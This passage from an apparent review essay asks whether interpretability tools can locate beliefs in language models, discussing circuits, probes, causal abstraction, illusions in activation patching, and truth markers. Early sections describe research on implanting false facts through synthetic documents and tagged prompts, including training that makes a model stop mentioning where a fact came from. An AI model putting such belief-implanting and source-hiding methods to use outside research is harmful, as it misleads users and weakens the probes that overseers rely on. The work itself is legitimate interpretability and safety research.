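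**Robustness** is whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Claims taught through synthetic documents mostly survived, while those introduced by prompting and editing did not. Even in the successful cases, the model could be inconsistent. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

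**Internal resemblance** means that the model represents an implanted claim the way it represents true statements. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to distinguish true from false statements about other subjects, then applied them to the implanted claims. With both prompting and synthetic documents, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. But the prompted models stopped asserting the false claims under pressure, so a probe's classification is not enough to show that a model holds a stable belief.

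In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements implanted in the same way. The probes detected most of the false claims, but failed on all the claims about events after the model's original training and on three of the five about earlier events. The researchers caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text, and the probes may have detected those words.

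These findings weaken the case for identifying a model's beliefs by finding where they are stored. AlphaEdit, the method that most closely treats a belief as stored in a particular place, produced the shallowest results. Training on documents came closest to producing belief, and it didn't require knowing where the model stored anything. Smith and colleagues add that the model might still be playing a role after such training, and that deciding whether the training has worked is much the same problem as deciding whether an ordinary model believes something.

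The follow-up *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) shows that a model can pass such tests on a fact that isn't stored in its weights. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, where each document began with its fact in a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag and tested whether the model acted on it as its own knowledge, without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B did this 9 per cent of the time before the training and 86 per cent after training on 10,000 facts. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the trained model came close to models trained on documents about one particular fact, but it abandoned the fact more easily when challenged.

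Sutradhar and Roger state that behaviour can't prove belief, so they also examined activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into words the model is disposed to produce, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. A false fact in the tag brought up these words in the original model, but in the trained model it brought up no more of them than a true fact did. After further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, it passed more of the behavioural tests, but they acknowledge that it might only have learned to stop mentioning the source.

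In the same comparison, models trained with the older method on documents about one false fact also became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, while the model trained with tags kept most of that ability. An implanted belief may therefore seem deep partly because the model has become more likely to accept false claims in general.

With the tag, the weights encode a general tendency to treat whatever is in the tag as true. The new false fact itself is only in the prompt and the activations that the prompt produces, so a researcher who took the model's answers as a sign of a standing belief and searched the weights for it wouldn't find it.

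## Whether the circuit found is the only explanation

Even if a circuit for "French" passes every test researchers apply, a different circuit might pass the same tests, or the same circuit might have a second interpretation in which its parts represent something else. The argument's first premise is that an identifiable circuit produces the answer, but if several candidates do equally well, researchers can't tell from the tests which of them, if any, is the model's belief. Backup routes are one source of rival circuits, but the problem would remain in a network without them.

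### Every circuit in a very small network

Even a language model as small as GPT-2 Small has far too many possible circuits to check them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

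A network could compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B, through different intermediate steps. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and output 1 if only the first is true. Or it could check whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

| A | B | At least one is 1 | Both are 1 | Only A is 1 | Only B is 1 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
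| 0 | 0 | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | no | no | 0 |

Both methods always give the same answer, so only the network's internals could show which one it uses.

Méloux and colleagues began in the usual way, by finding circuits and then interpreting them. They ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They accepted an interpretation if it fitted the neuron's activations and the gates assigned to the neurons before it. On average, each circuit had about 536 such interpretations.

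A neuron can have several interpretations because a logic gate has only two values, while an activation can have many. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. These activations perfectly fit two interpretations. The neuron represents that at least one input is 1 if activations above 0.3 count as "yes", and that both are 1 if the cut-off is 0.7.

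The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it inside the network. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all. In total, this one network had 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

The total somewhat exaggerates the problem. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers when run alone, even if the full network didn't depend on it or some of its neurons did nothing useful. Adding an unnecessary neuron to a good circuit could produce another "perfect" circuit, which a minimality test like the one used on the indirect-object circuit might reject. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or smaller explanations still left more than one.

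Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they left out the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so a language model that has learned many tasks might have fewer explanations for each. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that transformers may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

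### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers who start with an algorithm and look for it in a network need a way to tell whether the two match. Causal abstraction is a theory of what counts as a match, and its main test is to make corresponding changes to both and compare the results. Suppose an algorithm finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state and then looking up its capital. Researchers think a certain part of a model holds the state, and they test this in four steps.

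1. They run the model on the Dallas prompt and on a similar prompt about Oakland.
2. They copy the part's value from the Oakland run into the Dallas run.
3. They make the same change in the algorithm by replacing Texas with California, which gives "Sacramento".
4. They check whether the model now answers "Sacramento" too.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps on which the model and the algorithm give the same output. Lindsey and colleagues ran an informal test of this kind when they replaced Texas features with California ones.

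If the model spreads its information about the state over many neurons, no single group of neurons can be swapped. Researchers then use an alignment map, φ, which converts a layer's activations *h* into a new list of numbers and can convert them back. They choose a few entries in the list to stand for the state, and swap only those:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{Dallas}})\ \text{with the chosen entries taken from}\ \phi(h_{\text{Oakland}})\big)$$

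A method called distributed alignment search trains the map so that the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. The map is usually linear, so each entry in the list corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

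1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network's neurons can be grouped so that the algorithm's steps come in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption about distinguishing inputs almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The one about outputs can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that it holds in practice.

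The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. Roughly, a layer's activations identify the prompt, so a complex enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with that prompt and produce activations that make the network give the same answer. The map would then be doing the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

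They also trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the indirect-object task. The algorithm chooses a name based on the order of the names in the sentence. When the map was itself a neural network, the swaps matched the algorithm almost perfectly in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The swaps also matched it in the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

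The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, so they seem better at detecting what a model has learned. But researchers need a reason to think that the model stores the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information isn't stored this way. Their results incline them towards the linear view, but they admit they can't formally justify it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task too.

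Testing on new cases may be a better safeguard. Sutter and colleagues found that a map no longer matched the algorithm well on names it hadn't been trained on. Requiring maps to generalise would exclude this one without assuming anything about linearity.

### A direction that works through a dormant path

Even a linear map can pick out something that the model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They explain it with a tiny network that copies its input to its output through three hidden neurons. For an input of *x*, the neurons' activations are *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is

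$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Suppose researchers run the network on the input 1 and patch in values from a run on the input 5. They can patch either the third neuron or the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. Patching a direction replaces only the activations' component along that direction with its value from the run on 5.

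| Run | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, third neuron patched | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, combined direction patched | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5. The disconnected neuron supplies the difference between the inputs along the combined direction, and patching that direction moves the dormant neuron away from 0. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries the input, although it contributes nothing in normal runs.

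This can easily happen in the MLPs of language models. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to carry the order of the names in the indirect-object task. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but only by 13.5 per cent after they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the entire MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. A direction they found in the residual stream passed the same checks, so the method doesn't always mislead.

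"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" also tests factual recall in GPT-2 XL. It searches for a direction in an MLP layer's activations that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" when the value along that direction is patched in from a prompt about the Colosseum. Some directions did change the answer, but the effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, and patching the whole MLP layer had little effect. A researcher could easily mistake such a direction for the place where the model represents the tower's location.

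The same mechanism may explain why editing a fact works at layers where tracing doesn't locate it. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention barely changed the answer. So ROME can work by activating a dormant path, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

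### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the test for illusions can reject good explanations. In the tiny network, the third neuron is the obvious right answer because it carries the input. But the second and third neurons both affect the output, so changes to them can cancel out, and part of the third neuron's direction therefore counts as disconnected. Removing that part leaves only 20 per cent of the patch's effect, and the output in the example becomes 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the correct neuron. Wu and colleagues conclude that patches like these reveal facts about how the network represents things.

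They are right that the test isn't enough by itself, but Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions after replacing an MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the directions don't depend on anything the MLP has learned. Alternatively, the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, and the patch might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think this is unlikely to be true of every MLP with such a direction.

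Wu and colleagues also note that the patch in the indirect-object task changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a task, so a large shift from just one of them is significant.

Wu and colleagues object that each direction for factual recall was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction could succeed just by making the model return the other prompt's answer, and would probably fail on any other pair. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

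This is good advice, but it is hard to apply to a belief about one fact. A direction for where landmarks are can be tested on new landmarks, but a direction for the Eiffel Tower's location would have to be tested on new questions about the tower, such as which river runs past it or which language its staff speak. Makelov and colleagues also say their factual edits need tests like this. Despite their disagreement, both groups think that changing "Paris" to "Rome" on one prompt doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

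### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature that responds to texts about a topic, such as France, shows that the model learned to represent that topic. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

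The researchers had a language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it, then measured how well a language model could use the description to tell which tokens activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, and the gap was narrower for the larger models. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

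The control suggests an explanation. Even in a random network, the word "France" normally starts with the same vector each time, so a feature can respond to it reliably without the network having learned anything about France. Features from the random models did tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract than a word. Heap and colleagues stress that they claim only that average scores don't show whether autoencoders find anything more in trained models.

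A convincing label for a feature isn't evidence that the label is correct. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku have better support, because replacing them changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Unlike the directions that distributed alignment search finds, these features were not trained to produce that change, so the search itself is less likely to have created the effect.

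### Choosing between explanations

Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if the aim is practical. Someone who wants to stop a model from giving a dangerous answer needs an intervention that works, even if others would work too. But "the model believes this" is a claim about the model itself, and a useful intervention may not support it.

Researchers also need separate evidence for what a direction represents. Even if patching a direction changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome", and undisturbed runs show that the model normally uses that direction, researchers still have to rule out other things it might represent before they can say it represents the tower's location.

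When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the one with more explanatory virtues, such as simplicity and unification (explaining many things at once). *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses several accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to compare interpretability methods, including circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders. It finds that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification and appeals to general principles.

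Unification, meaning how many different behaviours an interpretation explains, seems more useful than simplicity for deciding what a model believes. The simplest account of one answer may be a memorised link between two words, and its simplicity is no reason to think the model believes anything. Suppose one interpretation of a circuit explains why the model says "French", translates a sign in Paris correctly and recommends a French phrasebook, while a rival explains only why it says "French". That is a good reason to prefer the broader interpretation, because people also attribute beliefs to explain many different actions at once.

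Pluralists about explanation think that two explanations of a system can both be true if they answer different questions or describe it in different amounts of detail. An account of a model's attention heads and an account of its features could both be correct, just as a chemist and a cook can both explain why bread rises. Pluralism doesn't resolve the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found, because they compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. They also mention two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities. Some philosophers think evidence can't always settle which entities exist, and interpretability may face the same limit.

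### Which differences matter for belief

Only some differences between rival explanations of a model's answer cast doubt on the claim that the model believes French is the official language of France.

| What differs | Example | Threat to the belief claim |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | One explanation uses attention heads and the other uses features | None, if the two agree |
| Location | Two circuits both carry the fact about French | Small, but it is unclear which circuit is the belief |
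| Steps | The model either retrieves French directly or eliminates other languages | Depends on whether both methods involve the same fact |
| Content | The same part represents either the official language or a word that often follows "France" | Serious |

If two circuits differ only in location, someone could be sure what the model believes without knowing which circuit it used. Much of the argument would still hold if the first premise said only that at least one circuit produces the answer. The fourth premise would be harder to defend, because it identifies the belief with a part of the network. If 85 overlapping circuits all qualified, either the model would seem to have 85 beliefs with the same content, or one of the circuits would be the belief and there would be no way to tell which. Identifying the belief with whatever the circuits have in common might not help, because they might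 have very little in common.

A difference in content is worse because it changes which belief we attribute to the model. The neuron that can represent either "at least one" or "both" is a simple example, since the two interpretations disagree whenever exactly one input is 1. If a circuit for "French" is equally open to interpretation, finding it can't establish which proposition the model believes. Philosophers have long raised a similar problem about inferring beliefs from behaviour, and circuits were supposed to help by providing evidence that behaviour doesn't provide.

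Researchers may be able to tell which interpretation of a circuit is right by testing cases where the interpretations predict different answers. In France, the official language is also the most widely spoken one, so the answer "French" doesn't show which of these a circuit represents. In Senegal, the official language is French but the most widely spoken is Wolof. Researchers could copy the value of the relevant part of the circuit from a prompt about Senegal into one about Japan, and see whether the model answers "French" or "Wolof". This would work for a part that handles many countries. For a part that holds only the fact about France, they would have to change its value and then ask different questions about France, such as which language its laws are written in and which one people speak in cafés there.

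## When an internal state counts as a belief

Suppose tests like the one with Senegal showed that part of a model represents France's official language, and that the model uses this part whenever it answers "French". By the argument's fourth premise, that part is a belief. Representationalist philosophers would accept something close to this. They hold that believing French is the official language of France means having an inner state that has that content and plays the role of a belief. But they would want to know whether the part's content is a whole proposition, and whether the part plays the role of a belief rather than a supposition or a guess.

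### Concepts and propositions

Chalmers separates conceptual interpretability, which looks for the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which looks for the propositions it represents. Knowing only the concepts can mean missing the most important information. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A model with active features for France, French and official languages could be representing that French is the official language of France, that it isn't, or nothing that could be true or false.

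Most of the units with good evidence behind them represent concepts at best. Yona and colleagues' Obama neuron stands for a person, and Lindsey and colleagues' Texas features stand for a place. Chalmers thinks sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts than propositions, because a model can't have a separate feature for every proposition. Some features may not even represent concepts. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled "sycophancy" because it is active when the model is sycophantic, but a person can flatter others without having the concept of sycophancy. A feature that is active whenever a model writes "French" might likewise be only a tendency to write that word.

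To represent a proposition, a system also has to connect its concepts in the right way. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Feng and colleagues looked for such connections. They gave a model sentences about a small invented world, and trained one probe to find names in its activations and another to find countries. A third probe matched each name to its country, using a part of the activations where connected concepts have matching values. Together, the probes could extract propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The first two probes alone could not distinguish a text that put Greg in Italy and Maria in France from one that put Greg in France and Maria in Italy.

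The model had just read these facts, so the connections were in its activations. For a stored fact, the connection would have to be in the weights and link French to France as its official language, not just as a word that often appears nearby.

Chalmers accepts that a belief doesn't need parts that match the words of a sentence. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be true or false without being built like a sentence, and he counts such states as propositional attitudes in a generalised sense. If a pattern of weights had the right content as a whole, it wouldn't matter that no part of it stood for "official language". But the content would then be harder for researchers to determine, because they couldn't work it out from parts they had already identified.

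### Information and use

According to Chalmers, theories of what gives a mental state its content mostly rely on two conditions. Under the information condition, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant circumstances, such as those in which the system evolved or learned. For example, some neurons in the visual system represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such an edge is in view. Under the use condition, a state's content depends on what the state causes. If amplifying a pattern of activity makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats.

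Carrying information is not enough to make an internal state a representation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they don't represent it to the tree. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to distinguish information from representation, which also requires that later operations be sensitive to what the state is about. How a state is used may not be enough to determine its content either, since several contents may fit the same effects. Chalmers observes that information works well for perception and less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use handles abstract concepts better but often leaves their content indeterminate. More and more theories therefore combine information and use.

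The information condition is hard to apply to stored facts, because a correlation requires both things to vary. An edge is present in some images and absent from others, but the official language of France was French throughout the training text, so nothing in the trained model can vary with it. Activations can still vary with the prompt. If an activation appeared whenever a text mentioned France, that would suggest it is about France. If it took different values for France, Japan and Brazil, in line with their languages, that would suggest it carries information about countries' languages in general. Neither correlation identifies the single proposition that France's official language is French.

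Researchers could get closer by varying the fact itself. Deeb and Roger's strict definition of unlearning already depends on whether the weights would have been different if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949. Researchers could train many copies of a small model on texts about an invented country, changing only its official language, and see which weights changed with it. They would then have much better reason to think those weights carry information about that one fact than to think any activation on a single prompt does.

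In Chalmers's view, causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. A pattern is taken to represent that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris because restoring it brings back the answer "Paris", with no test of what the pattern correlates with. So a vector that only identified the tower could be mistaken for one that contained its location.

Chalmers lists three limits of the method. First, what it finds isn't robust, since the model doesn't handle the fact in the reverse direction and treats "cheese" and "fromage" separately, as if it were dealing with words rather than concepts. Second, the method isn't open-ended. Researchers have to choose each fact in advance and run extensive simulations for it, so they can't discover a belief they hadn't thought to look for. Third, it currently applies only to belief or knowledge, though he suggests that prompts such as "My goal is that" might extend it to goals.

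The limit on attitudes is the most serious one for the fourth premise. When researchers choose a prompt for causal tracing, they assume that the state it locates will be a belief, and the method doesn't test this assumption. They could also trace the answer to "In the novel, the capital of France is", and a peak in the results would look the same if the model were only describing the novel.

### The possibility of error

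Beliefs can be false, unlike the kind of information that tree rings carry. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) illustrates this difference with a rock and a thermometer. Both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer can be wrong, because only it has the function of representing the temperature.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of a text: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. She includes the third because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of her examples, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests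 that it took the noun "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation only makes sense if BERT has a state that can represent a word as a verb when it isn't one.

Harding also proposes a stricter test of use than ordinary ablation. It starts with a probe, *g*, which reads an activation vector *h* and gives a probability to each possible value of the property. The less certain the probe is, the less information the vector carries relative to that probe. An intervention *a* therefore removes information if it increases the entropy, *H*, of the probe's answer:

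$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big)$$

Suppose a probe for a country's official language gives French a probability of 0.97 and three other languages 0.01 each. The entropy is about 0.24 bits. If the intervention makes all four languages equally likely, the entropy rises to 2 bits. If the model also becomes worse at naming the language, that is evidence that it was using the information. Harding also requires that the entropy rise for every successful probe that plausibly resembles how later layers read the vector, and that the intervention leave the vector's other information unchanged. Zero-ablating a whole connection, as Yao and colleagues did, fails the second requirement because it removes everything the connection carries.

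Not everyone accepts the criterion about error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets similar conditions on information and use but leaves error out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't by themselves explain success or failure. Chalmers treats the possibility of error as a test that a theory of content should pass, not as something that determines content. A belief must be able to be false, whether or not that holds for representations in general.

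It is less clear what a language model's state would be wrong about. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" because many people make this mistake online. The answer is false as a claim about Australia, but it may be an accurate prediction of what people write. Whether the model has misrepresented anything depends on whether the state's function is to track capitals or to predict words. Harding avoids the problem by fixing the task in advance, and she applies her criteria only to parts of a system, not to what the whole system believes. Chalmers calls it a tricky question whether models' attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks models can represent at least the world's structure.

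One answer, which Beckmann and Queloz take from Mollo and Millière, is that training selects internal states for their effects and so gives them functions that they can fail to perform. This is a good reason to think the states have functions, but it doesn't settle which ones. Ordinary next-word training rewards "Sydney" whenever that is the next word in the text, even if the text is wrong. Mollo and Millière also suggest, as Harding reports, that later training can give a model tasks that involve the world. If a model was trained to give users correct answers, the case is stronger that it has a state whose function is to be right about Australia. GPT-2, the subject of much circuit research, had no such training.

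### Four conditions for a belief

A state can represent something without being a belief, as a thermometer's reading represents temperature. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that would make a representation belief-like. They look for an internal mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model uses in producing its output.

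Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief from outside don't work well on language models. If a person is offered either a dollar if it rains tomorrow or a dollar if it snows, they will choose whichever they think more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. However, researchers can read and change all of a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require any particular internal representation, and they leave open whether any model has one that meets their conditions. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and they chose the conditions partly so that a representation meeting them would be useful to people trying to understand the model.

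Accuracy requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on subjects where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. If attributing beliefs to a model is worthwhile, its true beliefs should help explain its success. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that an interpreter of an unknown language has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. They also consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

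The official language of France is a suitable subject for this test, and GPT-2 Medium answers correctly, but one right answer is very little evidence. Testing other countries means testing Yao and colleagues' general language circuit. That circuit ranks words, which isn't the same as accepting "French is the official language of France" and rejecting the same sentence with "German" in place of "French". Their experiments don't show how it treats complete statements.

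The second condition is coherence. The decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and the method should also work for sentences built with words such as "and" and "not". For example, a model that gives a statement a probability of 0.9 should give its negation about 0.1. Theories of rational belief generally require coherence, and so does measurement, because a method that gives different results for equivalent sentences isn't reliable. Without coherence, it is also hard to say that the model takes the world to be one way rather than another.

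Two findings count against coherence. Chen and colleagues found that different wordings of a question often depend on different neurons, and edits fail to spread to related facts. Neither finding is decisive, because different neurons could carry the same content and an edit could be a poor substitute for learning. Researchers could test coherence more directly by changing the state that produces "French" and checking whether the model's confidence in "French is not the official language of France" rises as its confidence in the original statement falls. They could then repeat the test with a longer sentence that joins the fact to one about Japan.

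Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, so one decoding method works for all of them. Researchers could then develop a method using the locations of cities and apply it to learn what a model believes about job applicants, where they don't know the right answers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth.

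This condition conflicts with the argument's second premise, which requires the circuit to be specific to one fact, while uniformity requires something that all the model's beliefs share. Both could be true if content and attitude came from different parts of the network. Certain weights might link France with French, while a marker common to all beliefs showed that the model took this content to be true. Circuit studies have looked mainly for the weights or pathways behind an answer. The parts that their circuits share, such as the head used for both official languages and official currencies, seem to track a topic rather than whether a claim is true.

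The last condition, use, requires the representation to affect the output in the way a belief would. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a user who wants to stay dry in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. The researchers then shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation.

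Removing a circuit and finding that the model no longer says "French" is a much weaker test. Lindsey and colleagues ran a stronger one when they replaced a model's representation of Texas with that of California, which changed its answer to a question that never mentioned Texas. A similar test for France would change whatever represents the official language and check whether the model then recommended a different phrasebook. Even this result could be hard to interpret, because behaviour depends on aims as well as beliefs. A model that aimed to inform people and one that aimed to deceive them could both use the same true beliefs, but they would give different answers.

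### Markers of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein developed their conditions with truth probes in mind. A circuit produces an answer or a type of answer, while a truth probe, like those that Slocum and colleagues trained, looks for one marker of truth across many statements. In its simplest form, the probe learns a direction *w* and a constant *b*, and classifies a statement as true if

$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

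where *h* is the activation vector. The probe reads only the activations and never the statement itself. It may detect that the model distinguishes true statements from false ones, but it doesn't show how.

Early truth probes generalised badly. Azaria and Mitchell trained theirs for accuracy alone, on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes scored well. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, close to guessing, even when they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. A probe that had learned which words belong together would fail like this, because "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together in both versions.

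Researchers can easily add negations to the data, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. They can only train probes on statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labelled answers by training probes for coherence. For example, we can know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without knowing the number. But a probe could find a coherent set of claims other than the model's beliefs, such as what most Westerners believe. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile as well.

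Marks and Tegmark tried to fix these problems by looking for a marker of truth that held across logical combinations of statements. They also altered the supposed marker to see whether the model became worse at judging what was true. This tests whether the model uses the marker, as well as whether the marker carries information about truth. But the marker's direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein call weak evidence against uniformity. The probes worked better at later layers for more complex statements, so a method that searched the right layers for each type of statement might still find a uniform marker.

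Combining the two approaches would test the fourth premise better than either alone. Researchers could first find a marker that meets the four conditions, then change only the part of the network that seems to link France with French. If that part contained the belief, "French is the official language of France" should lose its marker of truth, and the model's other answers about France should mostly stay the same.

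### Memorised answers and stereotypes

Some systems give right answers without believing anything. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. A carefully written table could make its answers accurate and coherent. But the reply "French" and the reply recommending a phrasebook are separate entries, so changing one would not change the other. Blockhead therefore fails the use condition, because none of its states contributes to more than one reply.

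MLPs also look things up, but a memorised fact can still be a belief. People have to memorise official languages too, because they can't work out France's from the country's name. Blockhead is disqualified because its table goes from a whole conversation straight to a reply, whereas an MLP goes from a subject to information that later layers can combine with other information. The shortcuts that GPT-2 took on two-step questions suggest that smaller models may not combine information often.

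Yao and colleagues' circuit from names to religions is harder to classify. When the model produces a religion for a name, it could be representing that this person has the religion, that people with the name usually do, or only that the two words often appear together. Harding gives a similar made-up example. Given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell", GPT-3 answers that the patient was unwell. When "she" is replaced with "he", it answers that the doctor was unwell. One hypothesis is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male.

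If the hypothesis were right, the model would be using this representation to answer a question that isn't about gender, which is more than most experiments on stored facts have shown. But the same model might say, when asked, that doctors are as likely to be women as men. People, too, can sincerely reject a stereotype that still affects their judgement. On Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, the state would do fairly well on use and badly on coherence, so it would be belief-like only to a degree. That seems a better description than saying that the model either has the belief or lacks it.

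### What a character in a story believes

The clearest counterexample to the fourth premise as it stands comes from research on how models track other people's beliefs. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's open model Llama-3-70B-Instruct simple stories about two characters. In a typical story, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model then has to say what a character believes is in one of the containers. If asked about Carla, it should answer "coffee" for her own container and "unknown" for Bob's.

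Prakash and colleagues concluded that the model solves this in two steps. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second in the story, and stores the labels for Carla and her container at the token for her drink. When a question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their labels to find the matching drink's label, "second". It then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

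Prakash and colleagues tested this by patching activations from another story into the original one. In the other story, the characters came in the opposite order, the drinks were different, and the right answer was "tea". Patching the last token of the prompt after layer 56 changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the model had already retrieved the word by that point. Patching the same token between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong in both stories. The patch had apparently carried over only the label "first", and beer was the first drink in the original story. These effects were consistent across 80 examples.

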